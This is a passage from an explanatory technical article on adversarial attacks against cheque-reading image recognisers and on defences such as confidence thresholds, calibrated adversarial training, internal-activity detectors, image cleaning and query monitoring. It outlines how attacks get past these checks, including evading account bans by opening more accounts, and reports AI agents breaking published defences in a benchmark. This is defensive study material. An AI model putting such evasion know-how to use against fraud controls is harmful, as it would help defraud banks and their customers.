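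The attack also may not have reached the highest confidence possible. Its stated objective is to maximise confidence, but in the published procedure the targeted search on each field ends once the target becomes the top reading. A search that stops there can still produce high scores if the last flip has a large effect, as it evidently did on some cheques. The 13% is the result of one search method and may not be the most an attacker could achieve. Some of the 92 cheques on which the attack failed may also be vulnerable, since a greedy search can miss flips that work only in combination.

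### What the cross-check stopped

SCAR fooled the digit and letter networks almost every time, but the attack on cheque software succeeded about one time in six. Balkanski and colleagues say the cheque systems are much harder to fool because they read the two amounts independently. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the cross-check, because the researchers don't report how often each model misread its own field.

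If the attack could always make the digit model read the target amount, it must have fooled the word model 17% of the time, and reading the words prevented 83% of the frauds that would have succeeded against the digits alone. If the attack was equally effective on both models, and success on one didn't depend on success on the other, it fooled each about 41% of the time (0.41 × 0.41 ≈ 0.17), and the cross-check stopped 59% of the attacks that would have succeeded against a single model. If the word model was easy to fool, the cross-check added almost nothing to the digit reading.

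The experiments also differed in other ways. The commercial recognisers may be better than networks trained for a research paper. The attack on cheques had to produce one particular wrong amount, while any misreading was enough for the digit networks. Each query to the commercial software was expensive, so the researchers couldn't search as freely.

There are no figures for how often the attack made each model read the target amount, or how often it produced two wrong readings that disagreed. These figures would settle much of this, and a bank testing its own system could record both with little extra work.

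Whatever those two numbers are, a success rate of one in six is more than 8,000 times the one-in-50,000 rate in the earlier invented example of accidental errors.

### The scores and queries the attack needed

Each high-confidence success took an average of 10,372 queries across the two fields. If the other attempts took as many each, the researchers made roughly 80,000 queries per high-confidence success. They also needed the software to return its confidence with each reply.

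This makes the attack a realistic test for a supplier, a bank or anyone else with a licensed copy, but much harder for an outsider. A supplier can make it harder still by returning only the final reading, or by limiting how many near-identical images a customer can submit. Neither step changes the model, so it would still misread an altered image found another way, such as by attacking a similar model.

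Researchers have since attacked document readers without using scores. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) uses only the text that the reader returns. Its method makes small random changes to the image, measures how similar the resulting text is to an earlier output, and uses the differences in similarity to estimate which changes do the most damage. This works well for a page of text, because a few wrong characters already show that the changes are having an effect. A three-digit amount gives much less information, because the reading tends to stay at 401 until it suddenly changes. The method also relies on small changes in brightness, and converting the image to black and white would erase most of them. Hiding the scores therefore protects a cheque reader better than it protects a service that transcribes whole pages.

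### Later work and evidence of real fraud

Two years after the cheque experiment, Bayram and Barner (2022) proposed ECoBA, another attack on black-and-white images, in *A Black-Box Attack on Optical Character Recognition Systems*. They mention bank cheques as one reason to study such images. They tested ECoBA on three classification networks and two data sets, and compared it with earlier methods. Their results add to the evidence that recognisers of single characters are vulnerable, but they didn't test agreement between two fields, so the questions about the cheque result remain open.

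None of these experiments is evidence that criminals have used adversarial cheques. Balkanski and colleagues argue that the vulnerability is serious because cheque fraud is common, citing an American Bankers Association survey that put US banks' losses at $1.3 billion in 2018. That figure covers cheque fraud in general, and the researchers don't attribute any of it to images altered to fool a recogniser.

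Recent criminal cases show that fraudsters study banks' controls. *A check-fraud ring's playbook, and how banks caught on* (Pape, 2026) describes a Florida ring that trained its recruits to avoid setting off bank alerts. *Check fraud ring stole $7M from nine banks, credit unions* (Pape, 2026) covers a federal indictment quoting texts that helped deposits get past fraud controls. Coaching people to avoid alerts differs from searching for pixels that change a reading, and it doesn't require access to a recogniser's scores. These cases show that criminals have a motive to get past automatic controls, but not that anyone has used an adversarial image to do it.

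A real attack would also be hard to recognise. If a bank finds that it paid $701 on a cheque for $401, the obvious explanation is an ordinary misreading. To identify an attack, an investigator would need the original image file and a reason to examine the edges of the strokes, where the only trace might be about 27 altered pixels out of several hundred thousand.

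## Training a recogniser to be unsure about altered inputs

A supplier of cheque-reading software can retrain the recogniser on altered images. The aim may be to make the model read them correctly, or to make it unsure about them so that its confidence falls below the threshold and the software flags them.

### Adversarial training

An ordinary recogniser learns from clean images labelled with their correct readings. Training adjusts its parameters to reduce a loss, usually −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives the correct reading. The loss is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 4.6 when p is 0.01.

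Adversarial training attacks the model at every step. The program takes a batch of training images, searches for the alteration of each image that raises the loss most, and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images, which keep their correct labels. Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave the method its standard form:

- choose the parameters to minimise the average, over training images x, of the highest loss on any x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ k

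The search for effective alterations has to start again each time the model's parameters are adjusted, because an alteration that worked against the old parameters may not work against the new ones. Some researchers train only on altered images, while others add an equal number of clean ones, which usually improves accuracy on clean images but makes the model less robust to alterations.

The method can reduce accuracy a lot. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele report that their ordinary network misread 8.3% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs, while one trained on an equal mix of clean and altered images misread 16.6% and one trained only on altered images misread 19.4%. The difference was negligible on MNIST digits.

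Adversarial training also doesn't control how the model reads images changed by more than k. It makes the model confident in the correct reading within that limit, but the model may be confident in a wrong reading just outside it. The limit can't always be raised, because a larger one may include genuine images of another class. Suppose the data consist of one image of a 4 and one of a 7, exactly k apart. Adversarial training then requires the model to read each image as both a 4 and a 7. Stutz, Hein and Schiele proved that the model can do no better than always answer with the more common digit, so it always misreads the rarer one.

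### A target that slides towards a guess

They proposed teaching the model to lose confidence as the alteration grows. For each training image, the program searches within the limit for the most confident wrong reading it can find, which is the confidence-maximising objective described earlier. It then trains the model towards a mixture of the correct label and a uniform guess:

target = λ × (1 for the correct reading, 0 for the rest) + (1 − λ) × 1/m

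λ = (1 − size of change / k)^ρ

Here m is the number of classes, and ρ (rho) sets how quickly the target approaches a guess. The size of the change is the largest change to any one pixel. The researchers set ρ to 10, which gives these targets for ten digits:

| Change, as a share of the limit | λ | Target for the correct digit | Target for each other digit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
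| 0.1 | 0.349 | 0.41 | 0.065 |
| 0.25 | 0.056 | 0.15 | 0.094 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Half of each batch consists of clean images with their ordinary labels, so the model still learns to read. At distance k the target is a uniform guess, so in the case of the 4 and the 7 it no longer contradicts the other image's label.

The target is almost flat over the outer half of the permitted range, and the researchers expected the model to stay unsure beyond it. They tested this by gradually blending a picture of a 2 into a picture of a 7. The calibrated model quickly became unsure between the two, while a model with standard adversarial training gave confident readings throughout, even for blends that looked like neither digit.

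### Counting only the errors that pass

A model that flags documents needs a measure of error that takes flagging into account. Stutz, Hein and Schiele first set the confidence threshold so that it kept 99% of correctly read clean images in a held-out set. Attacked images played no part in this choice. They then defined the robust error at that threshold as

(images with a version that passes the threshold and is wrong) / (images with any version that passes)

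The versions of an image are the original and every altered copy within the limit, so ordinary mistakes count too. If 990 of 1,000 images have at least one version that passes, and 99 of those 990 have a version that passes but is misread, the robust error is 10%.

The evaluation used seven kinds of attack, many of them run repeatedly from different starting points, and kept the most confident wrong reading for each image. In the MNIST results below, pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1. Training used only changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, so the last two columns show results for alterations the models had not trained on.

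| Training | Every pixel, up to 0.3 | Every pixel, up to 0.4 | Any 15 pixels, by any amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 92.3% |
| Adversarial, half clean images | 1.7% | 100% | 23.9% |
| Adversarial, altered images only | 1.7% | 100% | 13.9% |
| Confidence-calibrated | 7.4% | 11.9% | 14.8% |

The model given standard adversarial training did better than the calibrated model against the attack used in training, but it failed completely when the limit on the size of the alterations rose by a third. The same increase raised the calibrated model's error by only 4.5 percentage points.

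The 15-pixel column is the most relevant to cheques, because conversion to black and white erases most of the smaller changes. In that column, the calibrated model did much better than the ordinary one but slightly worse than the model trained only on altered images. Fifteen pixels is about twice the seven flips that Balkanski and colleagues' greedy search needed for most digits.

A supplier of black-and-white recognisers would have to adapt the formula, because flipping a pixel changes it by 1, which exceeds the limit of 0.3. The supplier could instead measure the change by the number of flips. With a limit of 30 flips, the target for the correct digit would be 0.41 after three flips and 0.10 after 15. The researchers didn't try this.

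One attack could repaint a border two pixels wide around the digit, leaving most of the ink untouched. The error was 73.7% for the model trained adversarially on half clean images and 0.2% for the calibrated model. Another attack started from random noise and raised the model's confidence in some digit. The calibrated model flagged every such image, while the other three models in the table flagged none, so its training also reduced softmax's tendency to give confident readings of meaningless images.

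Results on colour images were more mixed. On photographs of house numbers, with changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, the calibrated model had an error rate of 39.1%, compared with 56.0% for a model trained adversarially with half its images clean. When ten pixels were changed by any amount, the error rates were 3.5% and 73.6%. On CIFAR-10, the calibrated model did slightly worse against the attack used in training, with an error rate of 68.4% compared with 62.7%, but it misclassified 10.1% of clean photographs instead of 16.6%.

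### What a weaker test would have reported

The error of 39.1% on house numbers combines 84 runs of the seven attacks. The best single run reached only 23.6%, and the next best 13.7%.

| Training | Third-best run | Second-best run | Best run | All runs combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial, half clean images | 51.9% | 52.0% | 52.1% | 56.0% |
| Confidence-calibrated | 13.6% | 13.7% | 23.6% | 39.1% |

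Calibration would have appeared to cut the error by almost three quarters if only the second-best attack had been used, but it cut the error by less than a third against all the attacks combined. A test that is nearly sufficient for one model can be far too weak for another.

The likely reason is that the training creates a flat region, where every digit has a probability near 0.10 and a small change to the image barely changes these probabilities. A search there has little to guide it towards a confident wrong reading, even if one exists. The result then depends on where the search starts, so an attacker who tries many starting points will find errors that a single run misses.

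Pang later tested a calibrated model on CIFAR-10 with a threshold that accepted 95% of correctly classified clean images. Under a standard attack, the model correctly classified 51.7% of the images it accepted. An attack that tried each wrong class in turn reduced this to 34.2%.

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, retrained the calibrated model and also attacked it by searching for the most confident version of each wrong reading. Its error on MNIST was 16.8% with changes of up to 0.3 and 24.5% with changes of up to 0.4, about twice the original figures. They counted flagged clean images as errors, but this explains little of the increase because the model flagged only 1.82% of clean digits. At 0.4, the calibrated model still did far better than standard adversarial training, which failed on every digit. On CIFAR-10 it did worse, with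 an error of 72.3% compared with 50.0% for standard adversarial training.

### Confidence after standard adversarial training

Standard adversarial training can make a threshold more useful even though it doesn't aim to lower confidence. Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, proved why. If an altered 4 receives a confidence of 0.99 as a 7, the probability of the 4 is at most 0.01, so the loss is at least 4.6. A model whose average worst-case loss is low can't have many images with such an alteration. For a wrong reading with confidence t,

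share of images with such an alteration ≤ average worst-case loss / −ln(1 − t)

If the average worst-case loss is 0.5, the bound is 72% at a confidence of 0.50, 22% at 0.90 and 11% at 0.99. But the bound applies to the loss under the worst possible alteration, which a search may underestimate.

The test used a network that Madry and colleagues had trained on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to about 0.03 per pixel. For each of 1,000 photographs that the network read correctly, an adaptive attack searched for the most confident wrong reading.

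| Largest change per pixel | Misread, no threshold | Misread and accepted, threshold 0.90 | Misread and accepted, threshold 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.010 | 11% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.015 | 14% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| 0.020 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 3.8% |
| 0.030 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 16.0% |

A confidence threshold of 0.99 stopped every attack at the smallest limit but let almost half through at the largest. It also always flagged about a quarter of the clean photographs that the model had read correctly. On an ordinary network, attacks at the smallest limit caused errors on 99.3% of photographs, and the same threshold reduced this only to 98.9%.

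Wu and colleagues suspected that the limit used in training was too large, because changing every pixel by 0.03 can also produce images that are close to random noise. They suggested requiring confident readings only near each training image and low confidence farther out, which is similar to what the calibrated method does.

### Pairing two scores

Pang started from the probability the model assigns to the correct reading, a score that a real system can't compute. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.90 to $701 on an altered cheque and 0.08 to $401, the true amount. The confidence is 0.90, but the score is only 0.08. If the model reads an unaltered cheque correctly at 0.90, both are 0.90. When the confidence is above one half, the score is above one half if the model is right and below one half if it is wrong, because two readings can't both have more than half the probability.

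The program doesn't have the correct amount, so Pang trained an extra part of the network to estimate this score. This part outputs a factor A between 0 and 1. Multiplying the confidence by A gives the rectified confidence. Ideally, A is 1 for a correct reading. For the altered cheque, it should be 0.08/0.90, about 0.09, making the rectified confidence 0.08.

The factor A doesn't have to be exact. If it is within ξ/2 (ξ is the Greek letter xi) of its ideal value and the confidence is above 1/(2 − ξ), the rectified confidence is above one half for every correct reading and below one half for every wrong one. For example, with ξ at 0.5, A can be off by up to 0.25 as long as the confidence is above 0.67.

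But an attacker can also look for an image on which A is badly wrong, and the operator can't measure A's error without knowing the true reading. Pang estimated that only about half of the attacked images in one experiment met the theorem's conditions.

The adaptive tests used five objectives, each of which pushed for both a wrong reading and a high rectified confidence. On CIFAR-10, the paired method kept higher accuracy than the baselines under all five. Another test searched for the smallest change that would both cause a wrong reading and defeat the extra score. The overall distance required was 3.28, compared with 0.87 to change the reading alone. This probably overstates the protection, because an attack counted as successful only if its rectified confidence was above the median for training images. A bank that set its threshold there would flag about half of its genuine documents.

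Under a standard attack, the method improved only slightly on plain confidence, raising accuracy on accepted images from 57.3% to 58.2% on the same kind of adversarially trained network. When Chen and colleagues retested it with stronger attacks, it did no better than plain confidence. Its error was 51.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.0% for plain confidence, and 8.8% on MNIST, compared with 8.4%.

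Researchers are still trying to combine several signals. *Learning to Verify* (2026) argues for building verification on complementary behaviour instead of a single confidence estimate, citing two-part models and agreement between models. It also notes that a detector has to recognise attacks it wasn't trained on, the kind on which standard adversarial training did worst in the MNIST results.

### The opposite attack

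Training a model to be unsure about altered images makes another attack easier. The attacker leaves the correct reading in place and lowers its confidence:

- choose x′ to minimise the model's confidence, subject to the reading staying correct and distance(x, x′) ≤ k

The model still reads the $401 cheque correctly, but the program flags it. A person confirms the amount, so the bank loses only the cost of a review. If an attacker gets thousands of documents flagged this way, the queue may grow until reviewers rush or an administrator skips the remaining reviews, and a misread cheque could then get through.

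*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, 2024) studied attacks that change a model's confidence without changing its reading. The attacks could lower confidence, raise it, randomise it or make it as misleading as possible. A few queries were enough to distort confidence seriously, whether or not the attacker had full access to the model. Existing defences and new ones designed for these attacks had significant limitations.

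Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, describe a network that correctly identified a Samoyed dog in a photograph with 40.1% confidence. After a change of at most 0.03 per pixel, it still identified the breed correctly, but with only 2.3% confidence.

Their attack alters the image so that the model's output approaches a mixture of the correct label and a uniform guess, the same kind of mixture that the calibrated method uses as a training target. If the uniform guess has five times the weight of the label and there are ten classes, the ideal output is a probability of 0.25 for the correct class and 0.083 for each other class. They propose adding such images to training with their correct labels, to make the model more confident about them. This works against calibrated training, which lowers confidence on altered images.

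### Charging the model for flagging small changes

The robust error defined earlier does not penalise flagging an altered image, so a model can score well by flagging anything that differs slightly from a clean image. Chen and colleagues found that the calibrated model did almost exactly this. For 99.3% of MNIST digits, some change of at most 0.02 per pixel, about five steps on the 0-to-255 scale, made the model flag the digit.

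The training formula partly explains why. If the threshold is 0.6, roughly the value used for house numbers, the target confidence falls below it once the change reaches about 6% of the limit, or 0.017 on MNIST. A scanner could easily introduce changes of that size, although a random change usually won't lower confidence as much as one an attacker chooses.

Their alternative score counts both flagging and misreading an image as errors when the change to it is within a fraction α (alpha) of the permitted limit. For larger changes, up to the limit, the model may flag the image without penalty, but a misreading that it doesn't flag is still an error. With a limit of 0.4 on MNIST and an α of 0.05, flagging counts as an error for changes of up to 0.02.

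| Method | α = 0 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Confidence-calibrated | 24.5% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Adversarial training, consistency check | 9.6% | 9.7% | 9.8% |

They also used a penalty that shrinks gradually with the size of the change r, such as (1 − r/k)², where k is the limit. Flagging an input changed by half the limit then adds a quarter as much loss as a misreading. With this penalty, the calibrated model's average loss was 0.955 and the consistency check's was 0.187.

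Their own method, the consistency check, starts with an adversarially trained recogniser and runs a small attack on every image it receives. On MNIST, it flags the image if it finds a change of at most 0.1 per pixel that alters the reading. This takes up to 20 extra rounds of computation per digit. Their adaptive attack searched for a wrong reading stable enough to pass the check.

This training can't prevent forced reviews either. When flagging a digit changed by up to 0.3 counted as an error, the version in the table withstood attack on only 12.3% of digits, and a version with a different form of adversarial training withstood attack on 0.4%.

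A bank might weigh these results differently. With the invented costs used earlier, a review costs $0.50 and an error costs $25, fifty times as much, so a score that counts unnecessary reviews and errors equally is too harsh on a model that flags a few extra cheques. But if an attacker can force enough reviews to delay genuine payments, each review could cost the bank more than $0.50.

### Why flagging is almost as hard as reading correctly

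Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that noticing that an image is suspicious is not much easier than reading it correctly, at least if computing time doesn't matter. Suppose a model reads a clean image correctly, and either reads correctly or flags every version within distance k. That model can be used to build a recogniser that never flags and reads every version within k/2 correctly.

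Suppose a model has this property for up to 30 flips on the digits of a $401 cheque, and an attacker flips 15 pixels. The new recogniser works as follows:

1. It gives the altered image to the original model. If the model accepts the image, its reading must be $401, because 15 flips are within its limit.
2. If the model flags the image, the recogniser tries every image within 15 further flips until the model accepts one, and outputs that reading.

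The search always succeeds because the unaltered digits are within 15 flips of the altered input and the model accepts them. Any image the search tries is at most 15 + 15 = 30 flips from the original, so an accepted reading can't be wrong.

The same argument applies to error-correcting codes. A code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct about half as many. The passport check digit detects any single wrong digit but can't correct it, because it doesn't show which digit is wrong.

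Nobody could run this recogniser in practice, because there are about 1.7 × 10³¹ ways to flip exactly 15 pixels in one MNIST digit. Wu and colleagues tried a practical search with a similar purpose, looking for the most confident reading near an attacked photograph. At the smallest limit, 352 of 9,000 attempted attacks had changed the reading. The search restored the correct reading in 94 of these cases and ranked it second in another 208.

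Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a recogniser that withstands changes up to k/2 can be turned into a slow detector for changes up to k. The detector flags an image whenever any other image within k/2 has a different reading. The consistency check approximates this with a quick search. If computing time is unlimited, the option to flag therefore doubles the distance a defence can cover, but cannot extend it further.

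The caveat about computing time means that a good fast detector might exist even if every equally robust recogniser is impossibly slow. Tramèr thinks this possibility is unlikely to explain very strong detection results, because current recognisers seem limited more by a lack of training data than by a lack of computation. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training can already produce recognisers that resist every attack tried on the training images but do much worse on new ones.

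This gives readers a way to check claims about flagging. One detector for CIFAR-10 claimed 75% robust accuracy for changes of overall size 2.9. If that was right, a slow recogniser would reach 75% for changes of 1.45, but the best known recogniser reached 30%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied recognisers far better than any that existed. Most had been tested only against fixed attacks. Kalita and Singh note that detectors that seem to work against fixed attacks often fail once the attacker knows about them.

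A claim can pass this check and still be too optimistic. The calibrated model's original error of 11.9% on MNIST, with changes of 0.4, implies that a slow recogniser could withstand changes of 0.2 on about 88% of digits. That was plausible, because the robust recogniser in Tramèr's comparison withstood changes of 0.25 on 94% of digits. But Chen and colleagues' stronger attacks doubled the calibrated model's error.

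### From single digits to whole documents

These experiments used MNIST digits, house numbers and small colour photographs, with one label per image, and none tested a full document reader. According to *JevAdvBench* (2026), which attacks models that make decisions from text, researchers usually test a model's option to decline on harmless inputs.

An amount has several digits, so it is more likely to be flagged than a single digit. If the digits behave independently, a threshold that flags 1% of correctly read digits would flag about 3% of correctly read three-digit amounts and 8% of eight-digit ones. Training on digits doesn't address errors in earlier stages, such as separating the digits in the wrong place.

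Recognisers that process a whole line need a new definition of a uniform guess. For one digit, a uniform guess gives each class a probability of 0.10, but for the three-digit amounts from $100 to $999 it gives each amount about 0.001. The training would also have to search for altered lines instead of altered digits, which takes more computation.

These experiments also can't show how calibrated training would affect the cross-check. Training both the digit model and the word model this way might make it much harder to find an amount that both read with high confidence. But an attacker needs only one such amount, and might still find it by trying a different one. To find out, a supplier could retrain both models and repeat the cheque attack, recording the confidence in each field and the share of unaltered cheques that the new threshold flags.

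## Checks that do not rely on the final confidence score

Confidence thresholds, cross-checks and calibrated training all work with the scores and readings from a recogniser's last step, which the attacks described so far are designed to change. Other checks use the activity inside the network, how the reading changes when the image is cleaned, the sequence of images someone submits, or the issuer's own record of the cheque. An attacker who knows about such a check can try to defeat it too, so its measured success depends heavily on how hard the testers tried to do so.

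### What counts as a fair test

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defences they examined, each of which had been accepted at a major machine-learning conference. In 2017, hardly any designers had tried adaptive attacks on their own defences. By 2020 nearly all did, but their attacks were too weak. Many had reused an attack that beat an older defence without adapting it to the new one.

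Another common fault was an objective that didn't match the attacker's goal. The cheque attack's sum of two confidences has this fault when a bank sets a separate threshold for each field. Even a perfect search can then miss an image that would pass, and the tester credits the defence for the attack's failure. The attacks that worked were usually simpler than the ones the designers had tried, and most were ordinary gradient searches with a better objective.

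No single strategy worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Five years later, in *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents, language models that can read files and write and run programs. The agents had to attack 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy under attack fell below half its accuracy on clean images. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 published implementations, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 simplified versions.

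Most of the failures are poor evidence that a defence works. In 20 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 40 failures, the agent never got the defence's code into a form it could attack, and in nine more it couldn't calculate gradients. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the programming library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacks. The agents used models from early 2025, and current models are far better at long programming tasks. Trying to break a defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, so a supplier that relies on a published defence should assume that attackers can afford to test it.

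### Activity inside the network

A network computes in layers, and the last layer produces the raw scores. In *SafetyNet*, Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017) built a detector that examines the layers just before the last. The detector rounds the output of each unit in those layers to one of two or four levels, and the rounded values form a code for the image. It flags the image if this code is more like the codes of attacked images from its training than those of genuine ones.

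Lu and colleagues found a trade-off that works against confidence-maximising attacks. If an attack stops as soon as the reading changes, the activity inside the network may look fairly normal, but confidence is low. If it continues until the wrong reading has high confidence, the activity becomes more abnormal and easier to detect. They therefore added a confidence rule to the detector. The rule divides the second-highest probability by the highest and flags the image if the result is above a limit, which was 0.25 for CIFAR-10 photographs. At that limit, the unaltered $401 cheque would pass, at 0.117/0.867 = 0.13, but the minimum-change version would be flagged, at 0.44/0.54 = 0.81.

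The next attack targeted the classifier and the detector together. The table gives the share of the resulting CIFAR-10 images that the classifier misread and the system still accepted.

| What the attack limits or seeks | Detector alone | Detector and confidence rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of pixels changed | 19.7% | 9.9% |
| Overall size of the change | 18.7% | 7.3% |
| Largest change to any pixel, in one step | 6.9% | 3.4% |
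| Nearest boundary with another class | 22.0% | 8.3% |

The attack in the first row is the closest to one on a black-and-white cheque. The same attack succeeded more often on ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, where 25.2% of the images passed the detector and 23.2% passed both checks. The confidence rule hardly helped there because the attacked images had an average confidence of 76.8%, close to the 81.6% of unaltered ones. The trade-off therefore tends to hold, but not for every attack.

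These tests also fall short of the later standard. Rounding leaves almost no gradient for an attack to use, so Lu and colleagues attacked a smoothed approximation of the detector, which they admit can differ a lot from the real one. Tramèr and colleagues describe a more direct approach that defeated many detectors. The attacker alters an image until the activity it produces in an inner layer matches that of a genuine image from another class. On a cheque, the attacker would alter a 4 until its internal activity resembles that of a real 7, so a detector of abnormal activity would have little to detect.

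Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019) put more effort into attacking their own method in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*. The method attaches a small classifier to each of three layers, and a fourth classifier combines their outputs into one score per digit. Unlike softmax probabilities, these scores don't have to add up to 1, so they can all be low at once. They fall as an image moves away from the training examples, and the program flags an image if no score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and a clean 4 scores 0.9 as a 4 and 0.1 as a 7. Partway through an attack, the image might resemble neither digit and score 0.3 for both, so the program would flag it.

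The attack uses the confidence-maximising objective with the new scores. This objective doesn't count a flagged input as a wrong reading, so it keeps pushing the search through the flagged region towards a high score for some wrong digit.

The researchers set the threshold to flag 10% of unaltered images, and they counted an attacked image as handled correctly if the program flagged it or read it correctly. Small changes moved digits away from the genuine examples, and the program flagged more of them. Larger changes moved digits close to genuine examples of another digit, and the program couldn't tell the two apart. The program did better than an undefended network, but only slightly better than an earlier version that examined the last layer alone.

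This helps explain why a confident wrong reading looks abnormal in one experiment and normal in another. In the robot-vision example described earlier, a large enough change to the image made the internal features of a detergent bottle match those of a real cup. A wrong reading may look abnormal inside the network only when the image's features lie between those of the two classes, and how far they move depends on how much the attacker can change the image.

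*FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2020) made the same kind of detector faster by comparing each image with fewer stored examples. For the single-layer version on MNIST digits, the number fell from 736 to 10. Accuracy on unaltered digits went from 98.4% to 98.5%, and robustness under attack stayed comparable. The tests covered changes of up to 5 in Euclidean length, equivalent to flipping 25 pixels from black to white. In the greedy search on black-and-white images, seven flips were enough for most digits, which is a length of only 2.6.

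Searches against the three-layer detector often got stuck in the flagged region, where the gradients almost vanish. Guiding the search with a smoother copy of the detector reduced the problem. The 2019 test may therefore have counted some attacks as stopped by the detector when they failed only because the search had stalled.

### A second model trained against the attack

*Learning to Verify* directly compares several checks under attacks made with full knowledge of each check's score. Its own method leaves the recogniser unchanged and trains a copy, the verifier, to recover the correct label from altered images. The method flags an image if the verifier gives the recogniser's reading a low probability. The paper sets each check to flag about 5% of clean images, then counts how many successful misreadings it accepts.

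| Check under direct attack | CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| Distance from typical internal activity | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Classifier trained on internal activity | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| Verifier | 57.2% | 56.9% |
| Verifier, attack with a limit on overall change | 95.6% | 94.5% |

The two checks on internal activity did no better than plain confidence. The verifier did much better against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, the kind it was trained on, but it accepted nearly everything when the attack limited the overall change instead. This may be partly because the overall limit was looser. A small colour photograph has 3,072 values, so changing each by the permitted 8/255 gives an overall change of about 1.7 in Euclidean length, while the attack that limited overall change was allowed 3.0.

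Nearly all the benefit came from training against an attack that targeted the verifier. Without that training, the share of misreadings accepted on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.8% to 99.8% in one comparison. The researchers also used patterns of internal activity to make the training images harder to recognise as attacks. This step improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images, but a version without it accepted fewer attacks on CIFAR-10 (51.1% instead of 57.2%).

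### Changing or cleaning the image first

Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi proposed feature squeezing in 2017 and tested it on MNIST digits, among other images. It compares the model's output before and after a mild change to the image, such as reducing the number of brightness levels or smoothing the image by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. The output for a clean strip should hardly change. Suppose the model gives $701 a probability of 0.95 and $401 a probability of 0.04 on an altered strip. If these become 0.15 and 0.80 after smoothing, the two probabilities have changed by 1.56 in total, and the program flags the strip.

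Reducing the number of brightness levels does not help with a cheque image that is already black and white, but smoothing still can. When a single extra black pixel sits on a straight edge, only four of the nine pixels in the 3 × 3 square centred on it are black, so a median filter turns it white again. But the same filter erases a genuine pen stroke one pixel wide, where only three of the nine are black, and it leaves wider bumps in place. An adaptive attacker can also look for a misreading that survives the smoothing, as in the attack on Kalita and Singh's similar consistency score.

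A system can also clean every image and read only the cleaned version, instead of comparing two outputs. *TopoReformer* (Kumar, Aravinthakashan and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on unaltered characters to compress an image and redraw it, which is meant to keep the overall shape and remove the attacker's changes. A second network adjusts the result to suit the recogniser. The name refers to topology, the study of features such as loops and connections that survive stretching. However, the training penalty uses distances between whole images in a batch, so it directly preserves which characters resemble each other, and only indirectly whether a particular stroke is closed or broken.

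The researchers tried adaptive attacks on MNIST digits and EMNIST letters. One attack averages its gradients over random variations of the image. Another replaces any step that is hard to differentiate with a simpler approximation when it calculates gradients.

| Attack | Success on digits, no cleaning | Success on digits, cleaned | Success on letters, cleaned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging | 99.1% | 9.2% | 28.3% |
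| Averaging and stand-in | 99.7% | 36.6% | 44.3% |
| Stand-in only | 99.6% | 81.1% | 84.5% |

In the last row, the cleaning stopped fewer than one attack in five. That row matters most because an attacker can choose the method, though Kumar and colleagues stress the first two.

Another test covered five recognisers that read whole words, using an attack that hides its changes in what looks like a watermark. Without cleaning, the attack produced the attacker's chosen text at least 98.9% of the time. With cleaning, it succeeded 44% to 88% of the time, depending on the recogniser. The adaptive attacks in the table covered only single characters, so an adaptive attack on words might do better.

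Cleaning an image can block the attacker's chosen reading without restoring the correct one. On one recogniser, cleaning attacked images raised the share of characters read correctly from 48% to 71%. At that rate, a three-digit amount would be read correctly only 36% of the time if errors were independent. A bank would do better to flag any reading that changes after cleaning than to trust the cleaned image.

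### Watching for a search

The attack on cheque software needed more than 10,000 queries per confident success, nearly all of them slight variations of one image, a pattern no honest customer would produce. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed looking for this pattern with a stateful defence, which stores past queries and compares each new one with them. This can reveal the search even if each image looks harmless. According to *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023), the 2019 system measured a query's average distance from the 50 most similar queries on the same account and banned the account if that distance was too small. On many online services, an attacker can get around such a ban by opening more accounts.

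Blacklight, a later system, compares queries across all accounts and rejects any that is too similar to an earlier one. It rounds the pixel values, splits the image into segments and computes a short code, or hash, for each segment. It keeps 50 of these as the image's fingerprint. If the segments are 20 pixels long and one starts at every pixel, a 784-pixel digit image has 765 segments, and flipping one pixel changes at most 20 of them. Consecutive queries in the greedy search differ by at most two pixels, so they share at least 725 segments. This kind of monitor should detect the search almost immediately.

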